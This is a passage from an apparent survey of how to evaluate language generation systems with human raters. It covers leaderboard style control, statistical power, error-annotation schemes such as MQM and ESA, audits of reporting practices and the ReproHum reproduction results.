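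In an invented example, X beats Y 60% of the time, so the logarithm of its odds of winning is 0.41. X's answers are usually 50% longer, which is a length difference of 0.2, and the regression coefficient for length is 1. Length therefore accounts for 0.2 of the 0.41. If both answers were the same length, X would win about 55% of the time.

In the 2024 ranking, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models after adjustment for length and formatting, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. But as Li and colleagues point out, a longer answer may be better because it includes the reasoning, in which case the adjustment would underrate the model. Researchers should publish both rankings, since the unadjusted one shows what people chose and the adjusted one estimates what they would choose between answers of similar length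 and format.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site now uses the same approach to adjust for other influences on votes. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with one model into comparisons of two. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias in May 2026, and has also tested adjustments for emoji and emotional tone. The right adjustment varies with the task. In August 2025 Arena made the plain Bradley–Terry model the default for its search leaderboard, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes style control for another public leaderboard.

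Arena counts only votes that people cast before they see the models' names. It also removes users with statistically unusual voting patterns and gives less weight to pairings that appear often. These measures don't help if a company tests many versions of a model in private and publishes only the best score, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of the paper's figures, including the share of open models on the leaderboard. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled the score of a model that it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release. Those new votes should gradually correct a score that was too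 high by chance.

### Forty-five scientists judge AI reviewers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a fuller analysis. In the study, 45 scientists assessed peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some reviews came from the journals' human reviewers and others from AI systems. The scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms. For each one, they said whether it was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it had any, they said whether the evidence was sufficient. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, highly significant and well supported.

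For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were fully positive, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer. Kim and colleagues also report each criterion separately. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than the best human reviewer's (86.2% vs. 92.3%), but the correct ones were more significant, averaging 1.61 vs. 1.39 on a scale from 0 to 2. An editor who worries most about false criticisms might still prefer the human reviewer.

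The team treated the paper as the unit of analysis because criticisms of the same paper are not independent. They calculated each reviewer's share of fully positive criticisms for each paper, then compared reviewers within papers. They used a cluster bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval around each reviewer's average. They drew whole papers at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, recalculated the average, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. The same method would suit the EBU's study of news assistants, which had thousands of answers to only 30 questions.

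GPT-5.2 led the best human reviewer by 11.6 percentage points, with an interval from 3.0 to 20.3. Treating the two reviewers' 1,581 criticisms as independent would give an interval from about 5 to 16 points, which is much too narrow.

Averaging by paper also stops a few very long reviews from dominating the score. One human review contained 72 criticisms, while the AI systems could make at most five per paper. The worst human reviewers scored 36.2% when every paper counted equally but 29.3% when every criticism counted equally. Kim and colleagues consider the five-item limit a stricter test for the AI systems. It could also help them, since a reviewer limited to five criticisms can leave out the weak ones.

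Grouping by paper does not fully account for differences between the scientists. Each assessed between two and three papers on average, and a scientist who generally likes the way AI systems write criticisms would favour the AI's criticisms every time. With 45 scientists this probably matters little, but it could be checked by fitting a model that also includes a term for each scientist's preference.

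### Correcting for many comparisons

If researchers run 20 independent tests at the 5% level and none of the differences is real, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Kim and colleagues compared five reviewers in pairs (the best and worst human and three AI systems), which makes ten comparisons of the fully positive rate. Their published p-values are for one comparison at a time. Applying the usual corrections to them gives different counts of significant results:

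| Method | Rule for ten comparisons | Significant results | Does GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer (p = 0.0091)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Each p-value must be below 0.05 | 7 | Yes |
| Bonferroni | Each p-value must be below 0.05/10 | 5 | No |
| Holm | Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stop at the first failure | 6 | Yes |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is no more than 0.05 × *k*/10, and accept the *k* smallest | 7 | Yes |

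Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. Holm never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so the main reason to use Bonferroni is that it is easy to calculate. Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It suits exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm.

If researchers named one comparison in advance as their main question, they do not need to correct it for the other comparisons they made. Otherwise, the report should state how many comparisons they made, including those on other criteria and those they decided not to publish.

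### How many outputs and raters?

Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, depends on the number of people asked. Card, Henderson and colleagues give an example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). If 65% of people prefer system B, a study that asks 100 people has a better than 80% chance of finding a significant preference, while one that asks 25 has about a 30% chance.

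A small study that finds a significant difference also tends to exaggerate it. With 25 people, a preference for B is significant only if at least 18 (72%) choose B, so every significant result in B's favour overstates the true figure of 65%. Occasionally, a small study finds a significant preference for the wrong system.

For ratings, the precision of a comparison depends on both outputs and raters. If every rater scores every output, the variance of the estimated difference between two systems is

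σ²_SI/N + σ²_SR/K + σ²_E/(NK),

where N is the number of outputs per system and K is the number of raters. The first variance, σ²_SI, describes how much the difference between the systems changes from prompt to prompt. The second, σ²_SR, describes how much it changes from rater to rater. The third, σ²_E, covers everything else. The standard error is the square root of the whole sum.

Here are the results if the three variances are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.72 (invented values). The last column is 2.8 times the standard error, which is roughly the smallest difference that a study would detect 80% of the time:

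| Outputs per system | Raters | Ratings per system | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 50, each scoring 6 outputs per system | 300 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

With three raters, collecting ten times as many ratings barely reduces the standard error, because the rater term stays at 0.09/3. Spreading the original 300 ratings over 50 people halves it. (In that row, the rater term is 0.09/50 and the last term is 0.72/300.) A report that gives only "three ratings per output" therefore leaves out essential information, because those ratings could come from three people or from 50. Using more raters does mean that researchers have to recruit and train more people, and can learn less about how consistent each one is.

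The figures for three raters are optimistic, because three people give only a rough idea of how much raters vary. Treating their ratings as independent is far worse, because with these variances the standard error would appear to be 0.06 instead of 0.19, and two equally good systems would differ "significantly" about half the time.

More raters can't make up for too few outputs, though. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 counselling experts rate simulated counselling sessions. They collected 162 ratings on each criterion, but these covered only 18 sessions, six for each of three AI counsellors. With the invented variances, six sessions per system and nine raters would give a standard error of 0.29. Tripling the raters would reduce it to 0.26, while tripling the sessions would reduce it to 0.19. The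 team did no sample-size calculation, because they used existing sessions, but they limited their conclusions to those 18.

### Planning by simulation

The formula works only if every rater scores every output, and it ignores the ordinal scale. Card and colleagues recommend simulation, which can copy the planned design:

1. Choose a true difference between the systems, and realistic values for how much raters and outputs vary.
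2. Generate a set of ratings with the planned numbers of raters and outputs.
3. Analyse them with the planned model and note whether it finds a significant difference in the right direction.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of successes is the power.

Their rating simulations needed seven values, one for each part of the mixed-effects model in the first table. Few papers publish how much raters vary, so they took the values from several large datasets. They then tested a design with three ratings for each of 100 outputs, the most common design at a major 2019 conference on language processing. When ratings varied as much as in most of the datasets, this design had less than 80% power unless the true difference was at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even when ratings varied less, detecting a difference of 0.2 points required at least ten ratings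 for each of the 100 outputs.

Howcroft and Rieser think these estimates are too optimistic for typical studies, because Card and colleagues simulated continuous scores, not ordered ratings. In their own simulations, a study with 100 outputs and three ratings per output needed an ordinal model to detect a fairly typical difference with 80% power, unless ratings varied unusually little. They also note that clearer definitions and some rater training can increase power. When one team introduced both and collected new ratings for existing outputs, the raters agreed more, so the same number of ratings could detect a smaller difference.

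Newer studies examine how to split a fixed budget between items and raters. Pandita and colleagues describe two other studies from 2026, which found that adding ratings per item often helped more than adding items. One found that 1,000 ratings in total could be enough, with more than ten per item. In their own results, the best split depended on how they compared the models. On the toxicity data, one rating for each of many comments worked best when they compared models only on the most common answer, but 10 to 40 ratings per comment was usually best when they compared the whole spread of answers. These studies tested how well models predict human answers, so their numbers don't transfer directly to people rating generated text. But the same reasoning applies to studying disagreement, and three ratings per output are too few to show much about it.

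Researchers should set the true difference in step 1 to the smallest one that would matter to a user. If an improvement of less than 0.3 points wouldn't change anyone's choice of system, the study only needs enough power to detect a difference of 0.3. The variances can come from similar studies or a pilot, but a pilot with five raters gives only a rough estimate of how much raters differ, so it is safer to try several values. Card and colleagues also warn against calculating power afterwards from the difference the study found, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky did in their GPT-3 experiment.

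A report should state the assumptions behind its sample size as well as the resulting numbers. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), a study of AI summaries of medical records, does this in two sentences. The researchers assumed at least five raters, scores spread evenly over a five-point scale, 80% power and a precision of 0.1, and calculated that each rater had to complete at least 84 evaluations. Readers can use these assumptions to judge the sample size. The even spread, for example, is doubtful because ratings of good summaries usually cluster near the top.

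## What can be learned from the outputs behind the scores?

A good statistical model can show that system B scores lower than system A and how certain that result is. To improve B, its developers also need to know what is wrong with its outputs, which requires someone to read them.

Published papers rarely describe what such a reading found. For *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) had planned to survey the kinds of errors that text generators make, but gave up because so few papers described any. They counted how many papers at three conferences mentioned errors at all, and how many included an error analysis, which sorts errors into types and counts them:

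| Conference year | Papers presenting a text generator | Mention any errors | Include an error analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 2020 | 35 | 19 | 4 |

Five of the 71 papers included an error analysis. The share was rising when the count ended in 2020, so it may be higher today, and the count covers only one research community. Van Miltenburg and colleagues blame the low number on page limits and on papers being accepted without an error analysis. The low number is also consistent with Hämäläinen and Alnajjar's finding that researchers hardly ever learned from evaluations what to improve.

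### From a score to a list of faults

Suppose system B summarises news articles and has an average rating of 3.5. A sensible first step is to read the 20 best-rated summaries, the 20 worst-rated and the 20 that raters disagreed about most. The worst-rated summaries show which faults raters mark down, while the best-rated show what B can do and sometimes contain a mistake that every rater missed. A summary that got both 1s and 5s may have a fault that only some raters noticed, or the rating question may have been unclear.

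Reading the worst summaries suggests which faults to look for, but not how common they are. Even if 15 of the 20 worst summaries attribute a quote to the wrong speaker, B might rarely make this mistake overall. To find out, the researchers need a random sample of B's summaries, preferably of new articles, because the developers have probably already fixed the faults in the examples they worked with.

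Next, the researchers sort the faults into types. They can take the types from a theory of language, adapt another team's list, or create their own by grouping the faults they have found. The people who label the summaries should not know which system wrote them. At least two people should label some of the same summaries so that the researchers can report agreement for each type.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues advise describing what is wrong with the text before looking for the cause. For example, if a footballer scored three goals but the match data list only one, even a perfect system will report one. Calling that error a "hallucination" would blame the system for a fault in its input.

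Here are invented results for 200 randomly chosen summaries from B:

| Fault | Short articles (120) | Long articles (80) | Average rating of summaries with this fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote given to the wrong speaker | 4 | 20 | 1.9 |
| Main point missing | 6 | 16 | 2.4 |
| Wrong number | 6 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Clumsy sentence | 36 | 24 | 3.3 |

Clumsy sentences are the most common fault but hardly lower the ratings. Misattributed quotes lower them much more, and they appear in 25% of summaries of long articles (95% confidence interval 17% to 35%), compared with 3% for short ones. The developers should probably work on these misattributions first. Wrong numbers also barely affect the ratings, which is more worrying because it suggests that raters didn't check them.

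The table doesn't prove that length causes the misattributed quotes, because long articles may also quote more people. The developers could test this with a new set of short articles that each quote several speakers.

A report should give these counts with the sample size, and define each type of fault with an example drawn at random from the summaries that have it. Researchers who choose the examples themselves will tend to pick the funniest or most shocking.

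### Raters' comments

Raters' comments in their own words may also reveal faults that the researchers would never have listed. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar found that researchers made little use of such comments. One team gave its 20 raters a comment box but concentrated on the answers to the fixed questions. Another tested its system in live improvised theatre and reported only hand-picked quotations from the reviews.

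Comments are more useful if researchers sort all of them and count how many raters make each complaint, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the raters' explanations in the Remote Labor Index. These counts are minimums, because if 12 of 60 raters mention a mechanical tone, some of the other 48 may have noticed it without writing it down. To settle this, researchers can ask a new group of raters directly about tone.

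### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have gone furthest in recording faults directly. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlight each error, label it major or minor, and assign it a category and subtype, such as mistranslation under accuracy or grammar under fluency. Roughly, a major error changes the meaning, while a minor one is a slip in grammar or style. A common formula subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, though some versions also vary the weight by error type.

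Suppose a system translates the Spanish for "Tuesday's meeting starts at half past nine. Bring your laptop." as "The meeting of Tuesday starts at nine. Bring you laptop."

| Marked words | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting of Tuesday | Style: awkward | Minor | −1 |
| at nine | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | −5 |
| you | Fluency: grammar | Minor | −1 |
| **Total** | | | **−7** |

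The weights are debatable. A translation with six misplaced commas would score −6, worse than a translation whose only error is a wrong time (−5), although only the second would make someone turn up at the wrong time. Scores also fall as texts get longer, so researchers should only compare systems on the same texts or calculate errors per 100 words.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a lighter method, ESA. Raters mark errors as major or minor without naming their type, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. The paper compared ESA with MQM on German translations by 12 systems and a human translator.

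A typical passage took 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM. The MQM specialists also earned twice as much per hour, so each passage cost nearly three times as much in wages. Both methods ranked 74 of the 78 pairs of translators in the same order as an earlier, high-quality MQM evaluation. Scores from two groups of ESA raters had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for two groups of MQM raters, but the MQM groups used different software, which may explain part of the difference. With ESA, however, developers don't learn the types of error unless someone sorts the marked errors afterwards.

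ESA is now the main method at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human evaluations for 16 language pairs, 14 with ESA and two with MQM. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 pairs. Professional human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that included them.

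Reading the outputs can help explain a puzzling score. In these results, Shy-hunyuan-MT averaged 88.2 out of 100 for translations into Chinese but 3.2 for translations into Egyptian Arabic, although automatic metrics had ranked it first for both. Kocmi and colleagues noticed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, which is probably why the score was so low. A developer who saw only the score might have concluded that the system couldn't translate into Arabic at all.

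For its 2026 evaluation, WMT (2026) chose contrastive ESA, in which raters see several translations of the same text side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this on translations from English into Japanese. With three translations on the screen instead of one, raters took 54 seconds per passage rather than 78, and two raters' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 17 points rather than 20. But they marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage rather than 1.9. Side-by-side marking is probably a good way to rank systems quickly, but developers who want a full list of errors may prefer to show raters one translation at a time.

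### Marking factual errors in reports

When a system writes a report from data, such as a match report from a table of statistics, raters can check every word against the data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe a scheme by Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter that sorts factual errors into wrong names, wrong numbers, wrong words and misleading context. Here is an invented report:

> The Hawks edged the Bulls 110–84 in Chicago. Reed led them with 24 points, and Cole also came off the bench to score 15.

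It contains four errors:

- **Name:** the game was in Atlanta, not "Chicago".
- **Word:** a team that wins by 26 points has not "edged" its opponent.
- **Number:** Reed scored 22 points, not "24".
- **Context:** "also" implies that Reed came off the bench, but he started the game.

Someone who hadn't seen the statistics could easily give this report a 5 for quality.

Some errors fit two types. If a report wrongly says that a player scored 24 points, and another player did score 24, the report could have the wrong number or the wrong name. Thomson and Reiter tell raters to choose the first type that fits, in the order name, number, word, context. Researchers can also count ambiguous errors separately.

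The main ways of collecting faults compare as follows:

| Method | Cost | Agreement | What it adds to a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Little time for raters, more for the researchers who sort them | Depends on the sorting | Faults that nobody had listed |
| ESA | About 34 seconds per passage | Moderate on scores, low on exact marks | Where the errors are and how serious they are |
| MQM | About 49 seconds per passage, from better-paid specialists | Low on marks, lower still on types | The type of each error |
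| Factual marking | Slow, because raters check every claim | Should be higher, because the data settle most disputes | Which facts are wrong, even in fluent text |

### Do raters mark the same errors?

Raters mark surprisingly different errors, even in translation. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human marks overlapped by at most 0.51 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical marks). Language models' marks overlapped less with the human marks, at 0.39 to 0.44.

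People don't repeat their own marks reliably either. In the test of ESA, Kocmi and colleagues asked the MQM specialists to mark the same documents again two months later. Only 29% of the errors overlapped, and only 12% also matched in severity and type. These specialists marked 0.53 errors per passage on average, while specialists in the earlier evaluation marked 3.37 in the same translations.

A passage without marks may therefore still contain errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's official ESA marks with those of highly skilled professional translators. The translators found 90% of the errors in the official marks, but the official marks included only 21% of the errors the translators found. The translators may have been stricter as well as more skilled, but a developer relying on the official marks would have missed most of what the translators objected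 to.

An error count is mainly useful for comparing systems when the same people marked the outputs under the same instructions. Using several raters helps because each catches errors that the others miss. Researchers can keep every rater's marks, then have a smaller, well-trained group sort them into categories, including "not an error".

### Objections to counting errors

At WMT25, literary texts received the highest scores, which surprised the organisers. Kocmi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The organisers had selected the news, speech and social media texts for difficulty, but not the literary texts. Raters who look for errors may also give a high score to a correct translation that loses the author's voice.

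Annotators can mark good passages as well as errors. One researcher re-marked 40 of the WMT25 documents translated into Serbian and highlighted "rewards", meaning passages that kept the meaning and sounded completely natural. GemTrans, a mid-table system, had the most, at 5.7% of its words, compared with 4.2% for the human translation and 3.6% for Gemini, but it also had more errors than either. A single score would have hidden this combination, though the finding rests on one person's taste. ESA's overall score also partly makes up for the limits of error marking, since raters can lower it for a lifeless translation that has no errors to mark.

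The instructions and categories also influence what raters find. Raters who can only highlight words cannot mark a missing sentence, so ESA includes a "missing" tag. When Zouhar and colleagues gave raters clearer instructions, a tutorial and a better-labelled scale, the number of marked errors rose from 2.8 to 3.5 per passage.

Raters may also apply their own rules. In the Serbian evaluation, some systems wrote in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. The official raters marked 77% of the words in one such system's translations as errors, while the researcher who re-marked them found errors in 15%. The official raters still gave these translations an average score of 82. Neither error rate is wrong if the alphabet matters to the client, but the evaluation should have had a separate category for "wrong alphabet".

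These problems are reasons to run a pilot, include an "other" category and publish the instructions, but they don't make ratings a safer choice. A rater who gives a 3 for quality also applies their own criteria for what counts as a fault, which readers never see.

Researchers who invent categories after reading the outputs can find a pattern to support almost any conclusion, which is the objection I would take most seriously if I were a developer.

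## How much do published studies report, and do their results repeat?

Readers can allow for an odd question or a tiny panel of raters only if the researchers report it. Several teams have read published papers and counted how often they include such details. Others have repeated published evaluations with new raters to see whether the results hold.

### Audits of papers up to 2022

In the audit that goes back furthest, Howcroft and colleagues searched all 578 papers from the main text generation conferences between 2000 and 2019 and found 165 with a human evaluation. Those papers contain 478 evaluations, counting each criterion separately. They omit the question that raters answered for 311 of the evaluations (65%), the definition of the criterion for 279 (58%), and the name of the criterion for 98 (21%). The auditors needed 25 to 30 minutes per paper to find the details that were reported.

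Gehrmann and colleagues checked 66 papers from 2021, drawn from three conferences, and found that 82% of the 48 with a human evaluation documented the set-up. Much of this large apparent improvement over earlier papers may come from a looser standard, because they counted any description and did not require a definition of each criterion. The papers did badly on other points. Only 58% said who the raters were, and 25% tested their results for significance. One paper released its raters' answers. None included an advance calculation of how many ratings were needed, and most used 100 outputs.

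Chiang and colleagues reviewed 80 papers that reported mean opinion scores at Interspeech 2022, a major speech conference. None gave enough detail for another team to repeat the test. The instructions were missing from 51 papers and the recruitment platform from 62. Another gap, in 68 papers, was how raters were selected or invalid answers handled. Because 72 papers did not report how many recordings each person rated, readers could not tell how much a few people had influenced the result. These omissions matter because the same team's experiment showed that different instructions can change which system ranks first, and that different recruitment can change the order of the rest.

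### Seven details out of twenty

Mei and colleagues carried out the most detailed of these audits. They collected 9,172 papers from the main language-processing conferences of 2023 to 2025. Using keyword searches and three language models, they picked out 1,891 in which people seemed to have judged longer generated texts, such as summaries, stories and dialogue. Five of the researchers then read a sample from 2024 and 2025 and found 284 papers that fitted the topic.

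For each paper, they recorded whether the authors had reported each of 20 details. The median was seven. Only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. Some details do not apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues would expect most papers to include 15 or 16. These are some of the results:

| Detail | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Criteria that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of outputs rated | 85% |
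| Number of raters | 77% |
| Anything about who the raters were | 71% |
| Reasons for choosing the criteria | 52% |
| Guidelines for raters | 52% |
| Inter-rater agreement | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Raters' pay | 29% |
| Rating screen or its code | 28% |
| Steps to ensure quality, such as training | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Rules for including or excluding raters | 14% |
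| Filtering of the ratings, such as attention checks | 6% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

Fewer than one paper in ten gave a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval for the human ratings.

When a paper omits a step, the researchers may have skipped it or done it without reporting it. Some teams probably trained their raters without saying so. Unreported power analyses are less likely, because a team that had done one would have good reason to mention it. Teams also seem to have chosen their sample sizes out of habit. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median study had three raters and 170 outputs, although the number of outputs ranged from 10 to 23,040.

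Among the papers that described their raters, half used people the authors called experts, 31% used students and 13% used the authors themselves. Authors may recognise their own system's output even without a label, and they have an interest in the result.

The true gaps in reporting are probably larger than the table shows, because the auditors gave credit for any information. A paper that reported only "three students rated the stories" would have received credit for both the number of raters and who they were. Agreement between the auditors was moderate, and they measured it on just five papers, so a difference of a few percentage points between two rows means little, though the difference between 98% and 6% is not in doubt.

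In the audit, the models that screened the papers identified human raters in about 61% of papers on longer texts in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of papers with human ratings still rose, from 446 in 2023 to 872 in 2025, because research on the topic grew so quickly. About half of the papers the researchers read by hand used an LLM judge.

Mei and colleagues also report that researchers increasingly have people and an LLM judge assess the same criteria, which makes it possible to check the judge. Their figures for one conference, EMNLP, rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. A language model produced these figures, and on a test set it answered this question correctly for only 76% of papers, so its errors could explain much of the change. In the papers they read by hand, Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting when studies used human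 ratings to check a judge.

All 284 papers come from one research community. Mei and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Awasthi and colleagues as evidence that human evaluations of language models in healthcare also lack standard procedures.

Authors rarely admit to these gaps. *What Limits Us?* (2026) sorted the limitations that language-processing researchers acknowledge in their own papers. Only 181 papers (1.13%) mentioned obstacles to repeating the work, such as missing documentation or incomplete code.

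### Trying to repeat published studies

A reproduction repeats an earlier evaluation as closely as its documentation allows. In the ReproHum project, labs in several countries set out to reproduce human evaluations from leading conferences and a journal. Reiter (2023), in *unresponsive authors and experimental flaws*, reports that the team began by identifying 116 papers it might be able to reproduce. None contained enough information for other researchers to recreate the experiment, and most authors were unable or unwilling to supply what was missing.

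Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, found that just 13% of papers had low enough barriers to reproduction and enough information, including what their authors could provide. Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, cite an estimate of about 5% for teams that rely on public information alone.

Even a well-documented study may not be worth repeating exactly. The ReproHum team found flaws in all but one of the experiments it had selected and had to redesign its project. Its later paper on common flaws reported flaws in every one.

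At first the labs tried to copy every detail of each original study. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports that the labs gave this up as infeasible and also decided that a sound evaluation should be robust to minor differences. When part of a procedure was unclear, the labs drafted a solution, the project team approved it, and both labs working on that study used it.

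### Scoring a reproduction

Two runs of an evaluation almost never produce identical averages, so researchers need to measure how close they are. For studies that give each system a score, Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, recommends measuring how similar each system's scores are across runs, whether the runs' scores correlate, and whether the same system wins each pairing.

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, include an example that shows why one measure is not enough. In a 2022 study, five raters scored the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. Another lab repeated this with five raters of its own:

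| Source of the questions and answers | Original mean | New mean | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.1 |
| Older system | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.9 |
| Reference | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.5 |

CV* is a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, with corrections for having very few runs:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s*\* / *m*

Here *n* is the number of runs, *m* is their mean score and *s*\* is their corrected standard deviation. For the new system, the calculation is:

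1. Subtract 1 from both scores, because the scale starts at 1. This gives 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the two scores, which is 0.61.
3. Divide it by 0.80, because a standard deviation from only two numbers tends to be too small. This gives 0.76.
4. Divide by the mean and multiply by 1.125 (the correction for two runs) and by 100. The result is 26.1.

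With two runs, CV* works out at very nearly the gap between the scores (0.86 here) as a percentage of their mean (3.28).

Belz and colleagues call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. They base these cut-offs on what earlier reproductions achieved, so a "good" result is good for a human evaluation but may not be close enough for a particular purpose. The story study averages 25.9, which is medium. The second panel gave lower scores than the first, but the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99, and all three pairs of systems come out in the same order. A developer can therefore still use the results to choose between the systems, but 4.71 is not reliable evidence of near-perfect readability.

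The same gap between scores gives a much larger CV* near the bottom of a scale than near the top. On a five-point scale, scores of 4.6 and 4.8 give a CV* of about 5, while 1.2 and 1.4 give about 66. Correlations are unreliable when a study compares only a few systems. With two systems they can only be 1 or −1, and with three, two random rankings have a one in six chance of being identical.

### Twenty-six evaluations run again

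ReproNLP was a series of events at which labs reported their reproductions, including those from ReproHum. The organisers expected the 2025 edition to be the last. Their final report lists 26 evaluations reproduced since 2023, each covering a single criterion. By their cut-offs, CV* was good for eight, medium for 13 and poor for five.

That is somewhat better than one might expect from *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), which found "worryingly low" reproducibility in earlier studies. However, the 26 are not a random sample, because ReproHum chose studies whose authors had cooperated and supplied very detailed information. Those authors may also have run better evaluations than the ones who did not reply.

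The 2025 results show how far individual studies differ:

| What raters judged | Raters in each run | CV* | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 7, 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning | unknown, 120, 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both reproductions |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5, 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
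| Whether a text keeps its meaning after a change of style | 6, 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4, 4, 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Whether scientific definitions contain errors | 2, 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

Together, the eight reproductions kept 29 of 41 pairs of systems (71%) in their original order. Random rankings would keep about half. But nine of the 12 reversals come from the study of style changes alone, where the system that originally came first with 90.3 out of 100 came last in the reproduction with 45.8.

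The results of the study of scientific definitions repeated least well. Two raters originally agreed that 16% of one system's definitions contained errors, compared with 67% of another's. The two new raters put these figures at 57% and 54%, so the large difference between the systems almost disappeared.

Belz and colleagues had language models judge the same definitions, and the models ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters. The researchers take this as a sign that the original result is probably closer to the truth, but the evidence is weak because language models and people can miss the same errors. For the study of style changes, the models' judgements did not clearly support either run.

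A single reproduction can also mislead, because the result may depend on which lab does it. In a study of meeting summaries, four raters scored seven sets of summaries for informativeness, and two labs repeated the study. Belz and Thomson report that the original results had a correlation of 0.99 with one reproduction and 0.01 with the other. The reference summaries scored 4.70 in the original study, 4.60 in one lab and 2.40 in the other.

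### Which evaluations repeat best?

Larger panels seem to make results more repeatable. Of the 14 evaluations with seven or more raters, only one had a poor CV*, compared with four of the other 12. This is expected statistically, but small panels can also give repeatable results. Three evaluations with three raters each had a CV* below 10.

Comparisons between outputs also repeated somewhat better than direct ratings, with an average CV* of 16.4 compared with 23.1. One likely reason is that a harsher panel can lower every system's rating, as in the story study, but not every system's share of wins.

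In the two evaluations with the highest CV* values, 149.7 and 84.8, raters counted redundancies in one and contradicted facts in the other. Counting is tedious, and raters may have applied different rules. The formula could also partly explain the high values, since counts of rare errors are close to zero, where a small difference produces a large CV*.

Belz and colleagues note that most of the lowest values come from scales with three or fewer options. Six of the eight good results used such scales, but so did 11 of the other 18, so the pattern is weak. None of these comparisons isolates a cause, because the studies differ in many ways. For example, studies that used direct comparisons often also had large panels.

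Even within one study, how well results repeat can depend on the criterion. Belz analyses a reproduction of ratings for three systems that wrote about news headlines. When raters judged social and political acceptability, two of the three pairs of systems stayed in the original order. For overall quality, all three pairs were reversed. Perhaps this happened because raters had to decide for themselves what "overall quality" meant, though results for hard factual questions can also repeat badly, as they did for the scientific definitions.

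### Does better reporting make results repeatable?

None of the 116 candidate papers contained enough information for another team to repeat its experiment. The ReproHum labs had far more information than the papers contained, but some of their results still contradicted the originals.

Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, point out that identical experiments can give different results because they use different samples of outputs or raters, as well as because of poor practice. In the speech experiment by Chiang and colleagues, a second group of nine listeners answered the same question but ranked the top two systems in the opposite order. Crowdsourcing platforms also change, so a team that follows every instruction in a 2021 paper will recruit different people, some of whom may now use chatbots to answer.

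Thomson and colleagues recommend systematic reviews that combine several comparable studies, but the field has almost none. Reviewers can combine studies only if each paper reports the questions asked and who answered them.

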